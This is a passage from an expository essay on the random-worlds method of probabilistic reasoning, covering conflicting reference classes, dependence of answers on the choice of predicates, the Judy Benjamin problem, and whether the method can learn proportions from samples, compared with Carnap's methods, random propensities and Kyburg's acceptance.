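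When the base rate is unknown, Pollock estimates it from the reference classes instead of assuming one half. Learning that 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists is itself a reason to expect that less than half of the whole population are pacifists, and one can solve for the share to expect. For these figures it is about 30%, which gives a probability of 0.13 for Morgan, the same as the maximum-entropy answer with the overlap left open. This improves on Dempster's rule but doesn't solve the problem, since for the two tests it gives about 0.37, which is still below the 0.4 for a single positive test. No rule can establish from the test figures alone that the disease is rare.

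Pollock remarks that Bacchus and colleagues obtain only the special case with a base rate of one half. This is true of Theorem 5.26, but the random-worlds method gives the general rule when the knowledge base includes the base rate and leaves the overlap open.

Thorn derives the formula for Nixon in a third way, as a direct inference from a class of pairs. The class contains every pair of a Quaker and a Republican in which both are pacifists or neither is. If there are ten Quakers and ten Republicans, and eight of each are pacifists, the class has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of pacifists and 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of non-pacifists. Nixon paired with himself is one of these 68 pairs, and 64 of them, or 94%, are pairs of pacifists. Thorn argues that this class should take precedence over Quakers and Republicans because it is more specific.

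Thorn supports the formula by listing properties that it has and that a reasonable rule should have. The one Thorn finds more or less beyond doubt is that the answer is one half when the share with the property in one class equals the share without it in the other. For example, if 60% of the residents on the south side of an apartment building own cars and 40% of those on the third floor do, then Robert, who lives on the south side of the third floor, is as likely to own a car as not.

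Knowing the base rate undermines this. If 10% of the town's residents own cars, car ownership is far more common on both the south side and the third floor than in the town as a whole, and the odds rule gives Robert a probability of 0.9. Thorn's conditions still allow the use of pairs when the town's figure is known, because the town is a broader class than either group of residents. So the pairs would still give 0.5, and for Fred they would give 0.02 even if the doctor knew that 5% of people get heart disease. But Robert is one person, and pairs of two different car owners are rare in a town with few cars. The share of such pairs is weak evidence of how often one person who belongs to both groups owns a car.

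### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert approach conflicting reference classes from machine learning. They agree that statistics alone cannot determine *the* probability for one individual. But insurers, courts and hospitals usually make many predictions, using a model that assigns a probability to everyone. It is easier to test whether the model's average prediction in a class matches the share of the class that turns out to have the property. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a reference class if the two agree to within a small margin ε. A model can be consistent with many overlapping classes at once, so nobody has to choose among them.

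Consistency with a few classes still leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 get heart disease. There are 1,000 with high cholesterol and 1,000 heavy smokers, with the usual 15% and 9%, and 200 patients belong to both groups. Both of these models match all the figures:

| Group | Patients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
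| High cholesterol only | 800 | 0.183 | 0.125 |
| Heavy smoking only | 800 | 0.108 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 8,200 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

Model A uses the formula without a base rate for patients like Fred, and Model B uses it with one.

Roth and Tolbert point out that the patients on whom two models disagree form a new class to check. Here, that class is the 200 patients in both groups, among whom Model A predicts four cases and Model B predicts 50. If the hospital follows these patients and finds 46 cases, Model A's predictions are too low by 0.21 on average. Adding 0.21 to each of them lowers their average squared error by 0.21², or about 0.04. Model A's average prediction is then too high in each of the original classes, so the hospital also has to lower its predictions for the patients with only one risk factor. Each sizable correction reduces the total squared error, which cannot fall below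 zero, so the process must end. By then the models can no longer disagree widely about many patients, and Roth and Tolbert conclude that two models that disagree that much cannot be equally well supported.

The idea builds on *multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness. Multicalibration requires a model to be accurate across many classes that one can identify with limited data and computing time. Roth and Tolbert add the classes on which rival models disagree.

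In the random-worlds method, Bacchus and colleagues judge an agent's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given a fixed body of knowledge. Roth and Tolbert instead judge predictions by whether they hold up as outcomes come in. On their view, 0.02 and 0.25 are both provisional, and outcomes for the next few hundred patients will show which is worse. This follows Reichenbach's advice to collect more data and adds a procedure for deciding which data to collect.

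The result is little help to a doctor who has the two published statistics and only one patient. It also requires that there be many people like Fred, because models' predictions can still differ for a small enough part of the population. For example, nobody can test a prediction about Quaker Republicans if Nixon is the only one.

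## Do the answers depend on the choice of predicates?

The random-worlds method can give different answers to the same question when an agent describes the situation with different predicates. Suppose the language has one predicate, White, and the agent knows nothing about colors. Then c is white in half of the worlds, so the degree of belief that c is white is 1/2. Now add the predicates Red and Blue, and tell the agent that everything is exactly one of white, red or blue. With five individuals, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible colorings, and c is white in 3⁴ = 81 of them. The degree of belief falls to 1/3, although the agent has only gained two words for things that aren't white. Bacchus and colleagues, who give the example, regard this as a serious problem.

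A change of language can also raise a degree of belief. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, start with the single word "colorful", which gets probability 1/2. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means having at least one of these colors, then seven of the eight combinations are colorful, so its probability is 7/8. Likewise, the base rate of one half that gave Fred an implausibly low risk of heart disease would be one third if the language divided people without heart disease into two kinds.

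Some changes don't affect the answers. Logically equivalent knowledge bases are true in the same worlds, so they give the same degrees of belief. Adding a predicate that the knowledge base doesn't connect with the others also leaves degrees of belief unchanged. If the doctor's language gains the predicate Tall, each old world becomes 2ᴺ new ones, one for each way of choosing the tall patients, and this factor cancels. It also cancels if the doctor knows that about 30% of patients are tall, because each old world still becomes the same number of new ones.

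The answer about white things changed because the language divided non-white things into red and blue but did not divide white things. If it also divided white things into two shades, two of the four colors would be white, and the degree of belief would return to 1/2. Halpern and Koller prove the corresponding result for maximum entropy, whose answers stay the same under any translation that divides every old possibility into the same number of new ones.

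### Tweety and Opus

In a second example from Bacchus and colleagues, changing the predicates changes one answer but not another. An agent knows that about half of all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and knows nothing about Opus. One way to write this down uses the predicates Bird and Fly. Another uses Bird and FlyingBird, and adds that every flying bird is a bird.

With the predicates Bird and Fly, there are four atoms, and the most even distribution puts a quarter of the population in each. Half of the birds then fly, which matches the statistic, and half of all individuals are birds. With Bird and FlyingBird, there are only three possibilities: flying birds, other birds, and everything else. The most even distribution puts a third of the population in each. Half of the birds still fly, but now two thirds of all individuals are birds.

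| | Bird and Fly | Bird and FlyingBird |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety flies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opus is a bird | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The two figures for Opus differ because the first language divides the non-birds into fliers and non-fliers and the second does not. Neither figure is based on any information about Opus or about how common birds are. The figure for Tweety is based on a statistic that both languages can express.

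Bacchus and colleagues remark that one can argue that the conclusion about Tweety holds under many "reasonable" changes of language. They don't give the argument, but the direct inference theorem supplies one. Suppose we replace each old predicate with a formula in the new language that doesn't mention Tweety, such as replacing FlyingBird(x) with "Bird(x) and Fly(x)". We can also add rules that connect the new predicates, as long as they don't mention Tweety either. The translated knowledge base still puts Tweety in the translated class, implies the same proportion, and mentions Tweety nowhere else, so the theorem gives the same result.

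If the agent knows only a range for the proportion of individuals with a property, the theorem guarantees that the degree of belief lies in that range, but where it lies can depend on the choice of predicates. When the proportion is known to be between 40% and 70%, the degree of belief that c has the property is 0.5. If the language splits the individuals without the property into two kinds, an even division among the three kinds would give the property a share of one third, so the degree of belief moves to 0.4, the closest value in the range.

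The condition about names matters here too. In the five-patient ward where four patients have hepatitis, suppose the doctor's language gains the predicate Drug, and she learns that if Eric takes the drug, he has hepatitis. This leaves open whether Eric is ill. But an ill Eric may or may not take the drug, while a healthy Eric cannot, so each earlier world in which he is ill now counts twice as much as each one in which he is healthy. The earlier counts of 20 and 5 become 40 and 5, and the degree of belief that he is ill rises from 0.8 to 0.89. This is the right change for someone who thought a healthy Eric had a 50% chance of taking the drug, but the doctor had no grounds for that figure.

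A change of language can affect how the method treats irrelevant facts more easily than it can affect direct inference itself. Suppose 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis and Eric is jaundiced and tall. With the predicates Hep, Jaun and Tall, the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8, and his height makes no difference. Now suppose the language also distinguishes two forms of hepatitis in tall patients, but not in others. The jaundiced patients with hepatitis then fall into three equal groups, two of them tall, and the jaundiced patients without it fall into two equal groups, one of them tall. Tall patients with hepatitis make up 0.8 × 2/3 = 53.3% of the jaundiced, and tall patients without it make up 10%. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is now 53.3/63.3, or 0.84. It would still be 0.8 if his height were unknown.

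The agent could ignore Opus's black feathers by Theorem 5.16, but the theorem does not apply to tall Eric because hepatitis also appears outside the statistic, in the rule that both forms are hepatitis. Dividing some groups more finely than others can bring the degree of belief about tall Eric arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

### A statistic about the jaundiced changes the number of jaundiced

Even with a fixed language, a statistic about a class affects the method's estimate of the class's size. Suppose the language has only the predicates Hep and Jaun, and the doctor knows nothing. The degree of belief that a patient, Tom, has jaundice is then 0.5. If the doctor learns only that about 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, it falls to 0.45, even though that statistic seems to have no bearing on how common jaundice is.

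To see why, let j be the share of patients with jaundice. Nothing restricts hepatitis among the others, so they divide evenly, and the entropy is

h(j) + j × h(0.8) + (1 − j) × ln 2,

where h(u) is again the entropy of the shares u and 1 − u. The maximum is where j/(1 − j) equals e to the power h(0.8), divided by 2. This is 1.65/2, so j = 1.65/3.65 = 0.45. In terms of worlds, each patient without jaundice multiplies the number of arrangements by 2, and each patient with jaundice multiplies it by only 1.65, because the statistic limits who can have hepatitis. Worlds with fewer jaundiced patients therefore have more arrangements.

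| Jaundiced patients with hepatitis | Degree of belief that Tom has jaundice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.49 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.45 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.41 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.35 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.33 |

Every figure other than 50% lowers the degree of belief, and none raises it.

The same arithmetic produces a well-known objection to maximum entropy. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) presents it with an example based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in a region divided into Blue territory, which is friendly, and Red territory. Each territory has a headquarters area and a second-company area, and she gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. Her headquarters then radios her that if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

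Van Fraassen updates Judy's beliefs by choosing the distribution that fits the message and has the lowest cross-entropy relative to her earlier one. Since the earlier distribution was uniform, this is the same as maximizing entropy. Her probability of being in Blue territory rises from 0.5 to 0.53. If the figure in the message is 7/8, it rises to 0.58, and as the figure approaches 1, it approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen jokes that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area makes Judy "indulge in wishful thinking". The figures for Tom are the same, with jaundice in place of Red territory and hepatitis in place of its headquarters area.

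Most people think the message should leave the probability of Blue at 1/2. Peter Williams, in correspondence with van Fraassen, pointed out a difficulty. If the figure is 1, the message amounts to "You are not in Red's second-company area." Three equally likely areas remain, two of them Blue, so ordinary conditioning gives 2/3. If the answer were 1/2 for every other figure, it would have to jump to 2/3 when the figure reached 1. Random worlds avoids the jump, since "all jaundiced patients have hepatitis" leaves three of the four atoms and gives Tom a probability of 1/3 of having jaundice.

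Grove and Halpern, who helped develop the random-worlds method, nevertheless side with the intuition. In *Probability Update* (1997), they treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, not as an instruction to Judy about what to believe. Headquarters might assign the four areas any probabilities that add up to 1, and Judy initially considers all such assignments equally likely. The total probability headquarters gives to Red is then independent of how it is divided between Red's two areas. So when Judy learns that the division is 3 to 1, she learns nothing about the total, and her probability of being in Blue stays at 1/2.

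Grove and Halpern's analysis depends on details missing from the story, such as which messages headquarters might have sent, and they think any good answer has to supply them. The analysis also depends on how the problem is represented, because "equally likely" has no unique meaning for a continuous range of assignments. They note that spreading the weight evenly over the squares of the probabilities would give a different starting point.

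Douven and Romeijn (2009) point out that every "smallest change" rule discussed for this case changes Judy's probability of being in Red, that the rules disagree on the new value, and that there is no principled way to choose among them. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* proposes using Jeffrey's rule, which assigns new probabilities to a set of exclusive possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities within each one unchanged. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues instead that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) also tries to make sense of the change in the probability of Red.

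### Being certain of the statistic in advance

Suppose a doctor's degree of belief that Tom has jaundice is 0.5, and the doctor knows that tomorrow's report will give the share of jaundiced patients who have hepatitis. If every figure except 50% would lower that belief, the doctor must already be certain that the figure will be 50%. By the laws of probability, today's degree of belief must be the average of tomorrow's possible degrees of belief, weighted by how likely each is. None of these is above 0.5, so they can average 0.5 only if all the weight is on 0.5.

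Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved a general result of this kind in 1971, as an objection to Jaynes. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, explains it with a die. Someone with no information gives each face probability 1/6 and so expects an average of 3.5. If they learn that the expected value is 5, maximum entropy gives probabilities that rise from 0.02 for a one to 0.48 for a six. The total probability of a one or a six rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and any expected value other than 3.5 would also raise it. But if the person is conditioning on evidence, their initial probability must equal the average of their possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is. They must therefore have been certain beforehand that the expected value would be 3.5.

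Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, called this "a difficulty verging on inconsistency". Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, had replied that the result shows how well maximum entropy agrees with Bayes' rule. Another defender, Arthur Hobson, argued that a prediction with probability 1 is only the best prediction from the available data and may turn out false. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected that defense. According to Yu, Teddy Seidenfeld later concluded that maximum entropy agrees with conditioning only under a degenerate prior, which puts all its weight on a single value.

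For random worlds, Tribus and Motroni are right about consistency. The method only conditions on a fixed prior, so it can't violate the rule about averages. It satisfies the rule because the prior is as lopsided as Friedman and Shimony said it must be. Among 1,000 patients, exactly 80% of the jaundiced patients have hepatitis in about one world in 10⁴². Brian Skyrms had described the same situation for the die in 1985. If all long sequences of rolls are equally likely, then in those whose average is close to 5, the faces occur in the maximum-entropy proportions. The rolls correspond to individuals and the faces to atoms, so this is a count of worlds.

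Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that every way of enlarging the space of possibilities implies some prior over the evidence, so critics must either accept this one or give up the approach. Every enlargement does imply such a prior, but some priors are much more sensible than others. Yu's own alternative treats all probability distributions over the six faces as equally likely. It also gives each face a probability of 1/6, but it spreads the expected value over a wide range. Doctors regularly see figures like 80% in medical statistics, so a prior that makes such figures practically impossible represents ignorance poorly.

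This criticism affects the answer for Tom much more than the answer for Eric. Once the doctor knows the 80% figure, Eric has hepatitis in 80% of the remaining worlds, however unlikely that figure seemed before. The 0.45 for Tom comes from comparing worlds with different numbers of jaundiced patients, and that comparison depends on the prior.

### Why almost every method has the problem

Halpern and Koller asked whether a better method could avoid representation dependence altogether. They consider any procedure that starts with the probability distributions compatible with what the agent knows, selects some of them, and concludes whatever is true of all the selected distributions. For example, maximum entropy selects one distribution, while pure deduction selects them all.

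A change of representation translates statements about one set of possibilities into statements about another. The translation must preserve "not", "and" and "or", and it must be *faithful*, meaning that one statement implies another exactly when the translation of the first implies the translation of the second. This rules out translations that add information, such as one that uses a single word for two properties that might not coincide. A procedure is *representation independent* if, for every faithful translation, it draws a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base.

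Halpern and Koller prove that such a procedure can draw only trivial conclusions from a knowledge base of statements that are true or false in each world. If the knowledge base implies a statement or its negation, the procedure can conclude that the statement is true or that it is false. Otherwise it can conclude only that the statement's probability is between 0 and 1. Statistics such as "about 90% of birds fly" are true or false in each world, so the result applies to every knowledge base that the random-worlds method accepts.

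Their sketch of the proof uses colors. Suppose a procedure with no information gives "colorful" a definite probability strictly between 0 and 1. Since we could translate "colorful" as "red", "red" must have the same probability, and so must "blue" and "green". But we could also translate it as "red, blue or green", which must have three times that probability if no object has two colors.

Using intervals instead of exact probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the procedure concludes only that the probability of "colorful" is at least 0.1, and its answers don't depend on the choice of predicates, then each of eleven mutually exclusive colors must also have a probability of at least 0.1, which adds up to more than 1. An upper limit below 1 fails in the same way, because it sets a lower limit above 0 for "not colorful".

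The theorem is compatible with the stability of the conclusion about Tweety because Halpern and Koller's translations can treat individuals differently, as the rule about Eric and the drug did. Some faithful translations of this kind are strange. In one of their examples, "x has Q" is translated as "x has Q, and so do c₁, ..., c₁₀₀". "Something has Q" then becomes "something has Q, and so do c₁, ..., c₁₀₀", and they agree that a sensible method might draw different conclusions from the two. However, they report that the techniques behind their proofs worked against every definition of representation independence they tried.

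Some representation-independent procedures go beyond deduction for knowledge bases that contain probabilities, but the known ones are useless. One of them only deduces, except that it turns "the probability is at least 1/4" into "the probability is at least 1/3". Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that a representation-independent method that ignores irrelevant information, in a certain minimal sense, can only deduce. They credit Jaeger with showing that this claim was too strong. They instead prove that no representation-independent method can treat unrelated properties as independent by default. Random worlds does this when it multiplies 0.8 by 0.4 to find the probability that Eric has hepatitis and is over 60.

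### Possible responses

One response is that the choice of predicates is itself information. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that someone who divides the non-white things into red and blue has shown which differences matter. Researchers in machine learning accept that no system can learn from examples without some such bias. Causal reasoning gives this view some support, since maximum entropy and random worlds both give odd answers when facts about actions and their effects are written in the most obvious way. Daniel Hunter found a representation that works for maximum entropy, and Bacchus and colleagues found a related one for random worlds, which they believe captures features of the situation that the obvious version leaves out.

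But the reasons people have a word for something are often unrelated to how common it is. Halpern and Koller imagine two agents who have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, and who have not yet observed anything. It would be strange if they disagreed about the distance to a tree, and stranger if they changed their minds after swapping sensors. The doctor has words for several forms of hepatitis because they need different treatments, and that is no reason to think hepatitis is common.

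Another response is to rely only on answers that don't change under reasonable translations. Bacchus and colleagues would like to characterize these answers, and say the figure for Opus is unstable because the agent lacks information that would justify any single value. The argument from the direct inference theorem shows that a large group of answers is stable, namely those for which the knowledge base fixes a proportion for exactly the class defined by what the agent knows about the individual. The answer for tall Eric is not in this group, so an agent who wants to ignore his height also has to decide which vocabularies are reasonable.

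Halpern and Koller show how to build that decision into the method. The method then starts with a set of priors instead of a single prior and updates each by cross-entropy, which is ordinary conditioning when the new information is a plain fact. Translating between two languages preserves the results exactly when the translation matches their sets of priors. For example, one can start with every prior that makes color independent of species. With no information, the probability that something is colorful can be anything from 0 to 1, but color and species remain independent. Translating "colorful" as "red, blue or green" preserves the results because it only relates color terms to each other. A translation that turns a statement about color into one about species need not preserve them.

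This gives up single numbers, at least where the evidence doesn't support them. Peter Walley did something similar in statistics in 1996, using a set of priors whose conclusions don't depend on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. Like Kyburg's intervals, these methods often give wide ranges, and the range depends on which priors one admits. If the set includes only priors that treat all individuals alike, a jaundiced patient about whom nothing else is known still has hepatitis with probability 0.8. For a tall jaundiced patient, the range is 0 to 1 unless the set also excludes priors on which height and hepatitis are related.

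## Can the method learn a proportion from a sample?

Direct inference starts from a known proportion, but nobody has checked every bird to see what share can fly. In practice, someone inspects a large sample, finds that about 90% of the birds in it can fly, and takes 90% as the figure for all birds. Bacchus and colleagues call this a leap and admit that random worlds alone does not support it, at least when one represents the sample in the most obvious way.

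The obvious way to represent a sample is to add a predicate S(x) for "x is in the sample". The knowledge base then consists of ‖Fly(x)|Bird(x) and S(x)‖ₓ ≈ 0.9 and Bird(Tweety). From this, the method gives a degree of belief of about 0.66 that Tweety flies, rather than the hoped-for 0.9.

The statistic restricts only the sampled birds, so at maximum entropy half of the other birds fly. Each unsampled bird multiplies the number of arrangements by 2, and each sampled bird multiplies it by e to the power h(0.9), which is about 1.38. The sample therefore makes up 1.38/(1.38 + 2), or 41%, of all birds, and the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66.

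Even this figure overstates how well the method learns from a sample. It exceeds one half only because Tweety might be one of the sampled birds, and in practice nobody samples 41% of all birds. If the agent also knows that the sample is 1% of all birds, the answer drops to 0.504. If the agent knows that Tweety is outside the sample, the answer is 0.5, regardless of the sample's size.

The method can infer from a population to a subset, as it did from birds in general to magpies. But when the agent knows the proportion only within a subset, no statistic links that subset to the rest, and Bacchus and colleagues describe the two as unrelated populations.

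### Why equal weights prevent learning

Giving every world the same weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each bird to decide whether it flies. The tosses are independent, so the results for some birds carry no information about the others.

Suppose an ornithologist examines 100 of 1,000 birds and finds that 90 fly. Intuitively, this is strong evidence that about 900 of the 1,000 fly, and the sample is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times likelier if 900 fly than if 500 do. But roughly 10¹⁶⁰ times as many worlds have 500 fliers as have 900, so among the worlds consistent with the sample, those with 500 fliers still outnumber those with 900 by a factor of about 10¹⁴². The most common number of fliers in these worlds is 540, which is the 90 in the sample plus half of the other 900 birds. A larger population would make the imbalance worse, because the number of worlds in which about half the birds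 fly grows exponentially with the population, while the evidence from a fixed sample does not.

Carnap's method I, which weights every colouring equally, has the same defect. Bacchus and colleagues remark in a footnote that Carnap apparently lost his enthusiasm for it because of this.

### Carnap's weighting of proportions

Method II, which gives equal weight to each possible number of black balls, does learn from a sample. With four balls, the all-black colouring has weight 1/5, and each of the four colourings with three black balls has weight 1/20. If the first three balls are black, only the all-black colouring and one of those four remain, so the probability that the fourth is black is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

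If r of n examined individuals have a property, method II gives the next one a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of having it too, a formula that goes back to Laplace. If nine of ten examined birds fly, the next bird flies with probability 10/12, or about 0.83. If 90 of 100 fly, the probability is 91/102, or about 0.89.

In 1952 Carnap placed both methods in a family with one parameter, λ. For a property that an individual either has or lacks, the probability for the next individual is (r + λ/2)/(n + λ). λ acts like a number of imaginary observations, half of them favourable, that the agent adds to the real ones. With nine fliers among ten birds, λ = 0 gives 0.9, λ = 2 (method II) gives 0.83, and λ = 10 gives 0.7. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches 0.5, and method I is this limiting case. The other extreme, λ = 0, is also unattractive, because an agent who has observed only one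 bird, which flies, is then certain that the next bird will fly.

Method II learns from a sample only if the language has no predicate that distinguishes the examined birds from the others. If the predicates are Bird, Fly and S (for "sampled"), the method gives equal weight to every possible set of counts for the eight atoms, so the share of fliers among sampled birds is independent of the share among the others. If 90% of the sampled birds fly, the expected share among the others is still one half. The sample is on average half of all birds, so the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

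### Random propensities

In 1992, Bacchus and colleagues developed the random-propensities approach, a variant that does learn from this encoding. It gives each predicate an unknown rate, or propensity, and each individual has the property with that probability, independently of the others. The agent initially treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Write p for the propensity to fly. A flying bird multiplies the weight of each value of p by p, and a flightless one multiplies it by 1 − p. After nine fliers and one non-flier, the weight of p is proportional to p⁹(1 − p). The probability that the next bird flies is the average of p under these weights:

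∫p¹⁰(1 − p)dp / ∫p⁹(1 − p)dp = (1/132)/(1/110) = 110/132 ≈ 0.83.

The integrals run from 0 to 1. The result matches method II's, as it always does for a single predicate, because a uniform prior over the rate makes every total equally likely.

Direct inference still works, because this prior also treats the possible bearers of a name alike. Bacchus and colleagues report that the approach, like random worlds, gives preference to narrower classes and ignores irrelevant facts.

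The difference from method II appears when there are several predicates. "Fly" has one propensity for everything in the domain, so what the agent learns about sampled birds carries over to both unsampled birds and cows. The obvious encoding therefore gives a probability of 0.9 that Tweety flies.

| Degree of belief | Random worlds | Method II | Random propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexamined bird flies, after nine of ten named birds did | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
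| Tweety flies, given that about 90% of birds in S do | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| An animal that isn't a bird flies, after the same ten named birds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this fault with giraffes. Under random propensities, "All giraffes are tall" leads to the conclusion that almost everything is tall. If the agent knows there are 100 giraffes, it knows of 100 tall individuals and no short ones, so its degree of belief that some other animal is tall is 101/102, or about 0.99.

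Something similar happens even without a count. In a domain of 1,000 individuals with the predicates Giraffe and Tall, the law that all giraffes are tall alone gives an arbitrary individual a probability of 0.87 of being tall. The probability is 0.93 in a domain of a million, and it slowly approaches 1 as the domain grows. If height and species were independent, it would be very unlikely for every giraffe to be tall unless giraffes were very rare or nearly everything was tall, so the law shifts weight towards both possibilities. Random worlds gives 2/3, because the law leaves three atoms and two of them include Tall.

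Bacchus and colleagues say the method learns "too often" because it treats any subset as a representative sample. They suggest that a good representation would reflect how individuals get their properties. A tall giraffe is evidence about giraffe genes, so it is strong evidence about other giraffes and very weak evidence about mice. Statisticians capture this with hierarchical models, in which each species has its own rate, drawn from a common distribution. But someone has to specify which groups share a rate, and the random-worlds method was meant to avoid such judgments.

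### Supplying the statistic from outside

Another repair leaves the prior alone and adds the lesson of the sample to the knowledge base as a degree of belief. If 20% of a sample of animals are tall, and the agent thinks the sample probably representative, Bacchus and colleagues suggest adding the statement

Pr(‖Tall(x)|Animal(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 0.2) ≥ 0.9.

The method needs an extension to take a degree of belief as input, because a degree of belief is not true or false in a single world. With the extension, if we believe to degree 0.9 that about 20% of the animals are tall, an animal called Clyde is tall with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. The 0.5 is the probability that random worlds gives if the share isn't near 20%.

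The repaired method is attractive because the agent can abandon the 20% figure if later evidence shows that the sample was biased. Suppose the next ten animals are all tall. That result is about 9,500 times more likely if half of all animals are tall than if a fifth are, so the belief that the share is near 20% falls from 0.9 to about 0.001. However, the degree of belief that the eleventh animal is tall rises only to 0.5, because the method can only fall back on one half when the 20% figure is abandoned. The 0.9 in the added statement also still comes from the agent's own judgment of the sample.

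Kyburg proposes accepting a statement as knowledge once it is probable enough. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997) he ties the threshold to what is at stake. If the ratio of costs to benefits in a set of decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 leads to the same choices as certainty, so the agent can treat the statement as true. New evidence can undo this acceptance. An agent could add a statement such as "about 90% of birds fly" to its knowledge base this way, using a sample it has gathered or a handbook.

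A knowledge base of accepted statistics can be less certain than each statistic in it. Kyburg proves that if each of k statements has probability at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has probability at least 1 − kε. Ten statistics accepted at 0.99 are thus jointly at least 0.90 probable, but for a hundred the bound falls to zero. Kyburg therefore allows a body of accepted statements to be jointly inconsistent. A scientist can be practically sure that each of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one isn't. Random worlds can't assign degrees of belief from all thousand and one statements, because no world satisfies them all.

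A more basic obstacle is that random worlds never gives the statistic a high enough probability to accept it. After a small sample in which 90% of birds fly, the degree of belief that about 90% of all birds fly is still practically 0, so confidence in the statistic has to come from outside the method.

### Induction based on direct inference

Kyburg's *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (1988) bases its treatment of sampling on the fact that almost all subsets of a set closely reflect the composition of the whole. It adds the principle that a larger sample makes any smaller sample contained in it irrelevant. So someone who has examined 100 birds, 90 of which fly, can't pick out ten fliers among them and argue from those.

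The philosopher Donald Williams had turned the same fact into an answer to Hume in *The Ground of Induction* (1947). Hume's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) presents it, is that one can't prove deductively that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because it isn't a necessary truth, and one can't support it by its past success without arguing in a circle. Stove defended and improved Williams's argument in 1986, and Timothy McGrew took it up again in 2001. Applied to birds, it goes as follows:

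1. Whatever share of a large population of birds can fly, about 99.7% or more of all possible samples of 2,500 birds have a share within three percentage points of it.
2. The birds we have observed are one such sample.
3. So, by direct inference, the share in our sample is very probably within three points of the share in the population.
4. In our sample 90% fly, so very probably between 87% and 93% of all birds do.

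The first premise follows from arithmetic. The share in a random sample of 2,500 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√2,500 = 0.01, and about 99.7% of such samples have a share within three standard deviations of the population's. The size of the population hardly matters, and the calculation doesn't assume that nature is uniform.

The random-worlds method supports the argument as far as step 3. The direct inference theorem covers sequences of individuals, so we can apply it to a sequence of 2,500 named birds. In every world, at least 99.7% of sequences of 2,500 birds have a share of fliers within three percentage points of the share among all birds. The degree of belief that the named birds do is therefore also at least 99.7%.

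One old objection is that the observed birds may not be a random sample. Oseroff (2017), in *a brief response to dr eugene earnshaw*, quotes a 1948 reply to Williams that his argument does not "make probable that most of the samples we select will match the population". Campbell and Franklin, in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument against the charge that it needs a random sample. The theorem partly supports them, because it doesn't require the birds to be drawn by lot, only that the knowledge base contains nothing else about the birds in the sample. But observers usually know more. An ornithologist who has watched birds only in Europe knows that the sample belongs to the narrower class of samples of European birds. Almost all of those samples match the birds of Europe, where no penguins live in the wild.

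Oseroff himself presses another objection, which many critics have made since 1947, that the same argument supports conflicting conclusions. It uses Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if someone has examined it and it is green, or if nobody has examined it and it is blue. A sample of examined green emeralds is therefore also a sample of grue ones. The argument then seems to show both that nearly all emeralds are green and that nearly all are grue, which would make the unexamined ones both green and blue.

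The condition on names blocks the second conclusion because it keeps the theorem from applying to "grue". The examined emeralds are the ones in the sample, so "grue" implicitly mentions the names of the sample's members. If those names denoted other emeralds, different emeralds would be grue, just as giving Eric's name to someone else changes who has the property "has hepatitis or is Eric". But the answer again depends on the choice of predicates, because someone whose basic predicates were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" by mentioning the sample, and for that person the condition would exclude "green".

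The most serious difficulty is the move from step 3 to step 4. In step 3 the agent has not yet used how many of the sampled birds fly. Step 4 adds that 2,250 of the named birds fly, so the names now occur elsewhere in the knowledge base and the theorem no longer applies. The degree of belief that the sample matches the population may then change, and under random worlds it falls from at least 0.997 to practically 0, since half of the remaining birds still fly. The two numbers are compatible because the sample and the population both have close to 50% fliers in nearly all worlds, and they differ only in rare worlds such as those in which 90% of the sample fly.

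If the argument is combined with Kyburg's acceptance, the result depends on whether the agent accepts that the sample matches the population before looking at it. An agent who does, and then finds that 90% of the sampled birds fly, considers only worlds in which 87% to 93% of all birds fly. Most of these worlds have a proportion near 87%, the end of the range closest to one half, so the random-worlds method gives Tweety a probability of 0.87 of flying. An agent who looks first never accepts the match and gives Tweety a probability of 0.5. Kyburg's rule that acceptance is tentative would require the first agent to withdraw the match on seeing the sample. Both agents would then give 0.5, and neither would learn from the sample.

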